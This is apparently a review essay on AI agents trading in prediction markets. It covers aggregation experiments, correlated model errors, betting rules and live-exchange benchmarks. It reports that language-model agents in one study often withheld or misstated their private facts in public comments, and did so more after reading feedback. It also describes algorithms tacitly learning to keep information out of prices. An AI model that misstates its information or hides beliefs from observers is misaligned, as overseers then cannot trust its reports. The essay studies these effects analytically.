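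A simple test for separability assigns each trader a vote, which can be any positive or negative number, for each thing it might observe. A yes-or-no contract is separable if some choice of votes makes the total positive whenever the contract pays and negative whenever it doesn't. In the Easy structure, a vote of +1 for a favourable fact and −1 for an unfavourable one works. In the Very Hard structure, each agent can vote −1 if it sees two favourable facts, +4 if it sees one of each and −10 if it sees two unfavourable ones. When all three facts are favourable, the total is −3. When exactly two are, it is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

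No set of votes works for the two coins. The totals for two heads and for two tails must both be positive, so the four votes must add up to more than zero. But the totals for the two mismatched pairs must both be negative, so the same four votes must add up to less than zero.

The Medium and Hard contracts pay for only one combination of facts, and Ostrovsky shows that such contracts are always separable. In theory, prices should therefore reach the truth in all four of Galanis's structures, however hard the reasoning is. This guarantee may be hard to rely on outside a laboratory, because a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*. They also show that prices reach the truth for nearly all contracts if traders can buy further information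 cheaply enough.

### How often prices reached the truth

The median market did very well in the Easy and Medium structures, less well in the Hard one, and no better than a coin toss in the Very Hard one. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a closing price is right if it was within 0.1 of the contract's true value and confidently wrong if it was more than 0.9 away.

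| Structure | Median probability on the correct outcome, January | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The perfect April result in the Medium structure is less impressive than the 80.6% in the Easy one, because agent 3 can solve the Medium problem alone. In the Easy structure, an agent that learned nothing from others would set the price at 0.75, which doesn't count as correct. Most Easy markets therefore did better than belief averaging.

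In the Very Hard structure, the stronger models were no better at finding the answer, but they were less often confidently wrong. Two thirds of the April markets closed within 0.1 of 0.50, compared with 37.6% in January. The average squared error was about 0.44 in January and 0.29 in April. A price of 0.50 has a squared error of 0.25, so both sets of markets would have done better on average if everyone had left the price there.

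Galanis describes the April prices near 0.50 as uninformative. That is true about whether the contract will pay, but the prices may be more informative about what the agents believe. Each agent's own information justifies a credence of 0.5, so these prices are what one would expect if the agents bet on their own credences and learned nothing from one another. The April agents also traded less, exchanging an average of 379 contracts in markets where each agent had one turn, compared with 1,229 in January.

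Galanis compares these results with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others think. Stronger models have come out since April and might do better.

### Capability, messages and feedback

More capable teams had better average results mainly because they avoided extreme errors. Galanis scored the January teams from 7 to 46 on an index of general capability. Moving from the lowest score to the highest reduced the average logarithmic penalty by 8.6 but had no significant effect on the median. A price of 0 on an outcome that happened incurred a penalty of 34.5, so a few such markets dominated the average.

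An agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own capability and fell by about £11 for each point of the group's average. Most models lost money. If everyone had traded as theory predicts, the agents would have earned an average of £25 each at the sponsor's expense. Instead they lost an average of £46 each, and the sponsor gained about £138 per market. An LMSR sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the closing price, as measured by the logarithmic scoring rule. The agents' losses therefore mean that closing prices scored worse on average than opening prices set without any information.

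In half of the configurations, agents could post public comments. They could have solved every problem by sharing their facts, but allowing comments made no significant difference to accuracy. Agents wrote about 84 words in their private notes and only 40 in their public comments, where they often withheld their facts or stated the opposite.

Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds of a market. Agent 3 did so in round 6 even when it knew it would trade again in round 9. Agents 1 and 2 showed no clear increase on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. Galanis takes this as evidence that agents responded to round numbers instead of planning ahead. That might also explain why telling agents to maximize profit over all rounds, instead of just the current one, had no effect on accuracy. Theory also predicts no effect, but it assumes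 that agents plan perfectly.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which agents first read a summary of the earlier results. Their accuracy did not improve, and they became more likely to withhold or misstate their facts. This was a limited test of learning from feedback. The agents read, for example, that capable agents earned more and that public comments didn't affect accuracy, but they received no explanation of how to infer a fact from a price and no record of their own past mistakes.

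### Wrong credences or wrong bets

Galanis measures the distance between the closing price and the truth. A wrong price could mean that an agent failed to infer what the others knew, or that it had the right credence but made the wrong bet. The agents' private notes can sometimes show which happened, as in one published example from an Easy market.

Agent 1 learned that its fact was favourable and correctly calculated a credence of 0.75. The price was 0.50, so it should have bought 110 Yes contracts, which would have raised the price to 0.75. It bought 534 instead. In its note, the agent recognized that this would push the price to about 0.995 but described that price as "still below my true belief". At a credence of 0.75, buying 110 contracts had an expected profit of £13, while buying 534 had an expected loss of about £65.

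Agents 2 and 3 each bought another 500 contracts at almost £1 apiece. On its next turn, agent 1 still reported a credence of 0.75 and calculated the expected value of its holding as £400.50. It could have sold the contracts for about £534, but it kept them.

The price after three trades was 1, the right answer, so a study of prices alone would find nothing wrong. An observer who took each price as the last trader's credence would think that agent 1 was almost certain. Agent 1's reasoning about the facts was sound, but both of its decisions were inconsistent with the credence in its notes.

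Mistakes like this could explain some of the confidently wrong prices. In the Hard structure, those prices were below 0.1, although no agent's private fact justifies a credence below 0.25. An agent with the right credence could push the price that low by buying too many No contracts, and a later agent could then draw the wrong conclusion from that price.

The prompt may have made such mistakes more likely. Galanis tried to help agents turn beliefs into trades by listing how different purchases would change the price. The published example lists purchases of 1, 5, 10 and 20 contracts, then a quarter, half, three quarters and all of what the agent can afford. For an agent with £1,000 at a price of 0.50, buying 20 contracts raises the price to 0.55, while buying a quarter of what it can afford raises it to about 0.94. An agent that wants to stop at 0.75 has to work out for itself how many contracts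 to buy.

Agents also had to give their trade before their private note in each reply, so a model that didn't reason silently before answering would have chosen its bet first and explained it afterwards. Okcu and colleagues found in their maze experiment that a model's actions can fit its beliefs less well when it can't reason first.

Galanis uses the notes mainly to study how openly agents communicate, and doesn't report how often the agents' stated credences matched their trades. Researchers could make that comparison from the logs of all the markets, at least for notes that give a number. A stricter test would be to ask each agent for its credence in a separate conversation before and after every trade, so that it couldn't adjust the number to justify its bet.

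### When everyone can calculate the right price

In earlier experimental markets, AI traders had appeared close to perfectly rational. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment that often produces price bubbles among people. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% per period, or shares, which paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, each share paid a final 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

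Each single-model market contained 20 copies of the model. Prices typically differed from 14 by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o, while the average price in human markets differed from it by about 21. But Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and prices in the GPT-3.5 markets kept rising. Of the three markets that mixed six models, two had prices that stayed near 14 and one had a bubble.

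These markets didn't require traders to learn from one another, because the instructions contained everything needed to calculate the value of a share. If every agent calculates correctly, each agent's credence about the value matches both the average view and the pooled view. Galanis's agents had to infer facts that only others had seen, so his results qualify the earlier picture. The models that Henning and colleagues tested are also well out of date.

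### Whether better information earns more money

If agents bet according to their credences, those with better information should gradually win the others' money. Qian (2026) tested this in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* with copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and in July 2026 reported results for agents using parimutuel betting, in which all stakes go into one pool and those who bet on the actual outcome split the pool in proportion to what they staked on that outcome. Qian fixed the predictions and success criteria before running the experiment.

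In the model, each agent divides all its wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to its credences. The difference between the growth rates of two agents, a and b, is then the average of

ln(a's share on the true outcome / b's share on the true outcome)

The size of the pool cancels out because both agents face the same odds. Qian also measured each agent's claimed information, which is how far its stated probabilities move on average from the starting probabilities. If the starting probabilities are q and the agent states p, the movement is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all outcomes. When agents update correctly, the difference in their growth equals the difference in their claimed information.

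Qian reports that this relationship held to within 0.046, inside the allowed error of 0.05. But in the main test, Qian asked agents for probabilities rather than having them bet, then calculated how their wealth would have grown if they had staked money in those proportions. The result therefore shows that the stated probabilities were fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that agents would bet on them.

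The test was also much easier than it sounds. In three of the four set-ups, all the agents had the same claimed information, so the predicted difference in growth was zero. In the fourth, the only predicted differences were between one agent and each of the other two, and they were about 0.085, so an error of 0.046 is more than half their size.

Three agents placed bets in a separate market that ran for 40 rounds and was repeated five times. They observed the same yes-or-no fact through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time, respectively. The agent whose sensor was never wrong ended every run with at least 99.9% of the money.

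This supports the prediction that money flows to the best-informed agent, but it doesn't show that the agents bet exactly what they believed. Suppose the agent with the 10% error rate had bet exactly what it believed, and its sensor had been wrong in four of the 40 rounds. Its wealth relative to the best-informed agent's would have been multiplied by 0.9 in 36 rounds and by 0.1 in the other four. If the two had started with equal wealth, it would have ended with about two millionths of the best-informed agent's money. Betting more boldly would also have ruined it, so the final wealth would have looked much the same.

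Another of Qian's markets provides evidence that bets sometimes departed from beliefs. Two copies of the model saw the same fact, so they should have finished with equal wealth, but they did in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Qian attributes the differences to random variation in the model's answers combined with all-or-nothing bets. In one round of the fifth run, no agent staked anything on the true outcome. Agents that divided their money according to their credences would always have had some money on it.

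### Copies that make the same mistakes

A market with many AI agents can still have few independent opinions. In the markets that Henning and colleagues ran, 20 copies of GPT-3.5 didn't correct one another's overpricing. They had the same instructions and tended to misunderstand them in the same way.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence by the correlation between forecasters' errors, written as ρ. If N forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

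N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of agents can be worth more than 2.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses an effective number of forecasters in this sense to study LMSR markets with ten AI agents. On average, an agent was wrong about 44% of the time. If the agents' errors had been independent, all ten would have been wrong on only about one question in 3,700. The agents were all right or all wrong far more often than independent errors would produce, and they tended to fail together on hard questions.

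In these markets, a formula converted each agent's stated confidence into a bet, so agents couldn't make the kind of mistake agent 1 made in Galanis's example. But the formula let an agent buy only the outcome it thought more likely. An agent that gave Yes a 60% chance would buy nothing if Yes was priced at 0.90, although it should have bought No. If all ten agents favoured Yes, none would push an excessive Yes price back down.

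The effective number of forecasters is also only a rough guide to the price. It gives all agents equal weight, but in these markets wealth carried over from one question to the next, and richer agents had more influence. The paper checks that the number tracks market accuracy but doesn't derive this from how prices form.

Copies of a model can still add information if they know different things, but two copies that have read the same document provide no more evidence than one. In Galanis's markets, three copies of one model each had a private fact, so no single copy could replace the other two. However, they shared a weakness in reasoning, so if one copy couldn't work out what a price revealed, the others probably couldn't either.

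In January, Galanis used eight teams of identical models and four mixed teams. Teams with a wider range of capability scores had slightly smaller errors among the worst-performing markets, but the range had no significant effect on the average or median error. The result is weak evidence about whether different models make different mistakes, because the range measures only differences in capability. The mixed April team combined models from three companies, yet it counted as almost uniform because their scores were 53, 57 and 57. The models in mixed teams also always traded in the same order, so an apparent effect of team composition could partly be due to which model traded last.

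A better test would give the same private facts to three copies of one model and to three equally capable models whose errors are known to be less correlated. Any difference in accuracy would then be easier to attribute to the correlation between their errors.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Identical traders can also learn to keep information out of the price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which several Q-learning algorithms, rather than language models, knew an asset's value before trading. Q-learning estimates by trial and error how well each action works in each situation.

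Each algorithm would profit from trading heavily on its information, but if all of them did so, the price would move towards the asset's value and all their profits would fall. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders normally would. They earned more, and prices became less informative. An observer who took the price as the traders' estimate of the asset's value would have been wrong, even though every trader knew the value exactly.

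Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happened. In one, when there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the algorithms learned to hold back while the price stayed near its usual level for a given value of the asset. If the price moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while. This worked like a threat, because it made it unprofitable for any one algorithm to stop holding back.

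When there was more random trading, or prices were more efficient, all of the algorithms gradually became too cautious. An algorithm that lost a lot of money on an aggressive trade through bad luck often stopped making such trades, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. An algorithm that overestimated a trade after good luck kept making it and eventually corrected its estimate.

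All the traders in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps produce both kinds of behaviour but isn't strictly necessary. They also suggest that real trading systems may become similar because firms build them on the same underlying models.

Aaron Brown, in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objects to calling this collusion because, by the paper's own account, there was no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone has done something wrong, but an observer trying to infer beliefs from a price lacks the information either way.

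It is unclear whether language models would behave like this. The agents in Galanis's markets didn't learn from their profits across markets, so they had little chance to develop such habits. If a developer trained copies of a model on trading profits, in markets where those copies met repeatedly, the conditions would be much closer to those that Dou and colleagues simulated.

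## AI agents trading on real exchanges

On a real exchange, an AI agent has to form a forecast, decide whether the price differs enough from the forecast to justify a bet, choose a stake and find someone to take the other side. Any of these steps can cause a loss, so an agent's balance is weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts are unless someone has recorded them separately.

### Six models with $10,000 each

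*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, and could search the web, write notes and trade.

| Model | Return over 57 days | Trades | Settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
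| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate initial predictions mattered most. But they measured accuracy by whether a model's first purchase in a market turned out to be right, not by scoring its probabilities. The share of winning positions has the same weakness. An agent that buys contracts at 0.20 makes money if 28% of them pay, while one that buys at 0.60 loses money if 52% do.

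Another limitation is that the results mostly show how well these models predicted temperatures and snowfall with a basic web search. The models could trade 29 series of contracts, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets.

Trading costs may account for much of the losses. Spreads on prediction markets are often 2 to 5 cents, so an agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% of its stake even if the market hasn't moved. If it did this 50 times, staking a tenth of its account each time, it would lose about 18% of the account even if its forecasts were good. The models closed more than half of their positions before the outcome was known, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much this cost them.

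Luck is also hard to rule out. By 6 February, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions on weather and financial markets. If the experiment had ended then, it would have had one successful trader. Five days later, Grok 4.20 lost 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it at once.

The same models also traded with real money on Polymarket from 9 February and lost only 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure seems too high, because their results imply an average loss there of about 11% from 15 February. The small Polymarket loss may also reflect how little some models bet there, as Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades and Grok 4.20 made 18.

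### Forecasts as accurate as the market's

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities and used a formula to turn them into bets. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. All the models received the same news and market prices. In each market, the formula placed a simulated $1 bet on the side with the higher expected return according to the model's probability.

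GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.187 for market prices, yet its bets returned only 94.3 cents per dollar. The other four models that Yang and colleagues highlight returned between 80.5 and 90.9 cents. A bettor who used the market's prices as forecasts and bet by the same formula would have got back 89.9 cents, which is a rough measure of the cost of betting this way without an independent opinion.

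Part of the problem is that the formula always produces a bet. If Yes and No both cost 52 cents and the model estimates a 50% chance of the event, either bet returns an expected 96 cents per dollar, so a sensible trader would make neither.

It also stakes one dollar on every market. Suppose a model puts a 2-cent contract at 3% and a 50-cent contract at 70%. If both forecasts are 1.5 points too high, the 50-cent contract still returns $1.37 per dollar on average, but the 2-cent contract returns only 75 cents. Small errors about unlikely outcomes can therefore cancel the profit from good forecasts elsewhere, especially on an exchange where longshots are already overpriced.

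*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) collected 36,165 predictions from seven models about Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026, and simulated purchases from the recorded order books. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 6.2%, while the other five lost money.

In this study, a model's stake was $10 times its stated confidence, whatever the contract's price. At a confidence of 0.90, it would stake $9 on a contract priced at 30 cents or at 89 cents. It also couldn't buy a contract if its confidence was below 0.60, so it had to pass up a 20-cent contract to which it assigned a 40% chance of paying out, even though the expected payout was twice the price.

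Cheng and colleagues counted how often the models picked the right outcome but didn't use a proper scoring rule, so the models' losses could come from the forecasts or from the formula. The two profits aren't strong evidence of skill either, because they come from a single week in which a few correct bets on unlikely outcomes produced very large returns.

### Bad forecasts and unused code

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. Agents received decades of match data, wrote their own programs to predict results and chose their own stakes, but had to place at least one bet, however small, on every match day. Each of five models played the season five times, starting with the equivalent of £100,000.

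| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Extra logarithmic penalty compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

The last column shows that the forecasts behind the bets were worse than the market's. An extra penalty of 0.080 means that Kimi K2.5's forecasts typically gave the actual result a probability about 8% lower, in relative terms, than the odds did. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% added to the losses, but bets on such forecasts would be expected to lose money even without it.

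The agents also failed to carry out their own plans. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly betting, but in 7 of the 25 runs an agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. In 9 runs, which may include some of those 7, the agent placed bets without a principled way of choosing stakes. One GPT-5.4 run did better by concluding that it couldn't beat the odds and cutting its bets to pennies.

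Grady and colleagues tested whether more help would improve Claude Opus 4.6. Neither a library of more than 30 research papers nor a different software set-up raised its returns. But the model earned more in three runs where it could see the experts' checklist for judging betting strategies, which suggests the data allowed better betting than the models managed unaided.

### The same forecasts under five betting rules

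Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, isolated the step from forecast to trade by keeping the forecasts the same and changing the betting rule. They used forecasts saved from the live Polymarket trading of their own system, Raven-Agent, and replayed the same contracts, prices and probabilities under five rules.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
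| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same contracts, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 only where the gap exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on contracts that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| The same 42 contracts, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

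The first two rules spent the same total of $580 on the same contracts, so the difference between losing 11% and losing 56% came only from how they divided the money. Proportional stakes lost more because the forecasts tended to be most wrong where they disagreed most with the price. The forecasts were also poor overall, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

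Raven-Agent's checks reject a trade if, for example, the price is out of date or the model's confidence in its estimate is low. Its stakes follow a quarter-Kelly formula with upper limits. The formula gives larger stakes when the gap between forecast and price is wider and when the outcome is more likely. For a gap of 10 points, it gives a stake four times as large on a contract costing 80 cents as on one costing 20. Wang and colleagues didn't try proportional stakes on the 42 approved contracts, so it is unclear whether the checks or the formula prevented the large loss.

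This is a very small sample. A bettor with no skill who placed 42 equal bets at even odds would earn more than 15% about one time in seven. The interval for Raven-Agent excludes zero, but it was calculated as if the trades were independent, and one piece of news could affect several of them. Some contracts hadn't been settled, so Wang and colleagues valued them at their latest market price. When they added 90 trades from an earlier period and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%.

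The replay is good evidence that the same forecasts can produce very different results, but much weaker evidence that Raven-Agent's rule would make money on new forecasts.

### How an accurate forecaster can lose

Gu and colleagues show that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money on average, depending on the betting rule. In their example, an event has three possible outcomes, and the forecaster is closer to the true probabilities than the market is, with a squared error of 0.918 against 0.980.

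| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability | Net position, Kelly | Net position, Brier-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +2.20 | +0.44 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.12 |

With three outcomes, a Kelly bettor divides each dollar in proportion to its forecast. It spends 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C, which buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts. One contract of each kind would cost $1 in total and always pay $1, so the real bet is how far each holding is above or below one contract, which the table shows as the net position.

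The forecaster is right that A is overpriced but wrong that C is. Betting against A gains 70 cents per contract on average, and betting against C loses 70 cents. B is correctly priced, so that bet breaks even. The forecaster disagrees with the market more about A (16 points) than about C (6 points), but Kelly positions depend on the disagreement relative to the price, which is 20% for A and 60% for C. The Kelly bettor therefore puts three times as much money into the bet against C as into the bet against A, and loses 28 cents per dollar on average.

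Gu and colleagues derive a different bet for each proper scoring rule. For the Brier rule, the position in each contract is twice the difference between the forecast and the price. This puts more into A than into C, and the expected profit is 0.32 × 0.70 − 0.12 × 0.70, or 0.14. They prove that in a sufficiently liquid market, a forecaster who scores better than the price under a given rule always expects to profit from the matching bet, and that essentially no other bet has this guarantee.

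The expected profit from such a bet splits into three parts:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price. The divergence measures how far apart the forecast and the price are, and for the Brier rule it is the sum of their squared differences. The liquidity loss is the extra amount a trader pays because their own buying pushes up the price. In the example, the score gap is 0.062 and the divergence is 0.078, so the total is 0.14 if the liquidity loss is zero.

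With an automated market maker like the LMSR, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so traders earn only the score gap. In a deep order book, traders can keep some of the divergence, so a forecaster less accurate than the market can still profit. For the forecaster from earlier who says 0.9 when the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, the score gap on a single Yes contract is −0.08 and the divergence is 0.16, leaving a profit of 0.08.

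The three-outcome example is weaker evidence against Kelly betting than it first appears, because "more accurate" depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, this forecaster is much worse than the market, with an expected penalty of 2.73 against 2.09, because it gave the most likely outcome only a 4% chance. A Kelly bettor's expected logarithmic growth equals its advantage over the market under the same rule, so a bettor with a positive advantage would expect a profit before costs. A betting rule therefore has to match the way accuracy is measured.

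The problem does not arise with a single Yes contract. A forecaster that is more accurate than the price correctly judges whether the contract is priced too high or too low, so any stake it places on that judgment has a positive expected profit before costs. The problem can arise when an agent bets on many contracts, because the agent can be more accurate than the prices on average and still put most of its money on the contracts it gets wrong.

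### Simulated and live profits with newer models

Gu and colleagues tested their rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated each bet at the quoted price, assuming the bet didn't move the market. The results below are for five leading forecasters using the Brier-based rule, as percentages of the money spent. The letters stand for different prompts.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
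|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the newest models in any of these trading studies, and both were more accurate than the market. GPT-5.5 was less accurate with either prompt, but it still made a simulated profit because it disagreed strongly with the price. Its return with prompt C could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −3.3% to +17.3%. These five were among the best of the 18, and most of the models lost money.

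Gu and colleagues' comparisons imply that full Kelly betting on the same forecasts would have lost everything for four of the five forecasters and returned more than 1,200% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kelly stakes become very large when a forecast is close to 0 or 1, so a few overconfident mistakes can wipe out an account.

They also gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, using a version of the Brier-based rule that adjusts its positions as prices change. It ended with $360.67, an 80% return after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. This shows that the rule can make money with small bets after real spreads and fees, but one run with $200 can't show that it would keep making money or work with larger sums. One of the authors, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in evidence that good forecasters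 can profit there.

### Telling the causes of a loss apart

An agent may lose money because its forecasts are worse than the market's, because it bets badly on good forecasts, because fees and spreads exceed its gains, or because it is unlucky. The studies differ in which of these causes they can detect.

| Study | Forecasts | Betting rule | Trading costs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities not scored | Chosen by the agent | Real, but not reported separately | One run per model |
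| Yang and colleagues | Scored against the market | One fixed formula | Market prices only | Intervals over 1,367 events |
| Cheng and colleagues | Right or wrong only | One fixed formula | Simulated order book | One week |
| Grady and colleagues | Scored on the bets placed | Chosen by the agent, with code on record | Bookmakers' margin | Five runs of one season |
| Wang and colleagues | Scored, then held fixed | Five rules compared | Recorded prices | Intervals over 42 to 58 trades |
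| Gu and colleagues (simulation) | Scored, then held fixed | Several rules compared | Spreads, but no price impact | Intervals over about 840 to 1,140 events for the five models above |

Bad forecasts caused most of the losses in KellyBench, and reckless stakes made the losses worse. GPT-5's forecasts in Prophet Arena were about as accurate as the market's, so its loss there must have another cause. The most likely causes are the fixed formula and the cost of betting. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the losses in Prediction Arena.

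In KellyBench, GPT-5.4 played the same season five times, and its returns ranged from −33% to +34%. With that much variation between runs, luck may explain a good deal of the ranking of models in Prediction Arena, where each model had one account.

Transaction costs are the least studied of the four causes. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replay Kalshi's order books with fees included and find that careless trading can lose money through these costs as well as through bad bets. But they tested only one language model, the small and now outdated GPT-4.1 nano, on four sets of markets.

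A better experiment would record an agent's probability just before each live order. Researchers could then score the forecasts, replay them under other betting rules, and recalculate the profit from the actual trades without fees or spreads. Running the same model in several accounts would show how much of the result was luck.

### What a position reveals about a credence

Prediction Arena didn't let a model put more than 15% of its account into one market. Suppose an agent has reached that limit by buying Yes contracts at 0.60 and intends to hold them until the event is settled. What an observer can infer depends on how the agent chooses its stakes:

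| Betting rule | Credence that fits the position |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Anything above 0.60 |
| Full Kelly | 0.66 or more |
| Quarter Kelly | 0.84 or more |

Because the limit caps an agent's position, the position doesn't show how far the agent's credence exceeds these figures. Without the limit, a full Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.90 would stake 75% of its account, but with it, the bettor takes the same position as one with a credence of 0.66.

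Even these lower limits fail if the agent plans to sell early. The instructions in Prediction Arena described two ways to make money: betting on the outcome, or trading on price movements and closing the position before settlement. An agent that expects a price of 0.60 to rise to 0.70 by evening may buy even if it thinks the event has only a 50% chance of happening.

It is no easier to interpret why an agent holds no position. In Prediction Arena, the exchange often rejected orders because nobody was offering contracts at the agent's price, and the agents couldn't leave an offer open for others to accept. An agent also has no reason to accept an existing offer if its credence lies between the best offers to buy and sell. An observer who can also see rejected orders can at least tell which agents tried to trade.

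A position is much more informative when a program sets the stake by a known formula. In one of Raven-Agent's saved decisions, it proposed staking 18.1% of its money on a No contract costing 34.6 cents. Under its quarter-Kelly formula, the credence in No must be

0.346 + 4 × 0.181 × (1 − 0.346) = 0.82

which is the probability that the system had recorded. An observer who assumed full Kelly betting would have calculated 0.46. The calculation also fails whenever one of the program's limits has reduced the stake.

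If the language model chooses its own stakes, instructions about risk are a poor substitute for such a formula. Prediction Arena reports that its models often ignored their risk instructions, though it gives no figure. KellyBench provides clearer evidence. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, which could never stake more than 25% of its money, but then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. An observer who took this for a full Kelly bet would infer that the model was at least 98% confident of winning.

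An agent that follows its instructions can mislead an observer just as badly. Grady and colleagues told agents to place only the bets that a systematic strategy recommended, so that they wouldn't use their memory of the season. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0, but its bets still reflected its statistical model's probabilities.

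## Using markets of AI agents for forecasting and oversight

A company might run a market of AI agents to get a forecast, such as the probability that a software release will fail. It then needs an accurate number and may not care what any one agent thinks. Or it might run the market to oversee the agents, in which case it wants to know what they believe, including things they wouldn't volunteer.

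Suppose ten log-utility agents with equal wealth trade on whether a program contains a hidden backdoor. One agent has found suspicious code and has a credence of 0.99, while the other nine have credences of 0.02. If they learn nothing from one another, the price settles at 0.117. That is a good forecast if about 12% of such contracts pay out, but an overseer who sees only the price won't know that one agent is almost certain. Averaging the agents' answers also gives 0.117, so the overseer needs to see each agent's answer or bet. The agent that found the code would stake 99% of its money on Yes.

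AI agents could be most useful for forecasting where people rarely trade. An essay in Asterisk (2026) describes Kalshi's weekly COVID markets of 2021, which attracted only about $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one put the chance of German cases exceeding a threshold at 3%. Omicron then pushed cases past it. AI agents could trade on such questions at little cost. The essay, whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, also predicts that many people will skip the market and ask a chatbot.

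### Prices compared with averaged answers

In the backdoor example, the price equaled the average answer, so the operator gained nothing by running a market. A market can do better than the average if agents learn from trades or if money flows to the better forecasters, but it can also do worse if agents bet badly.

In Galanis's markets, the typical price was more accurate than the average of the agents' private credences in the Easy and Hard structures, but not in the Very Hard one. However, that average is a calculation of what the agents should have believed, because Galanis didn't ask them separately for their credences.

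*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* compares a market of ten agents with a single agent. All were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between a true and a false answer to each question. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and the single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, since another batch of ten-agent markets in the same paper scored 70.4%. The paper doesn't report a majority vote or an average of the ten agents' answers, which would be the natural baseline.

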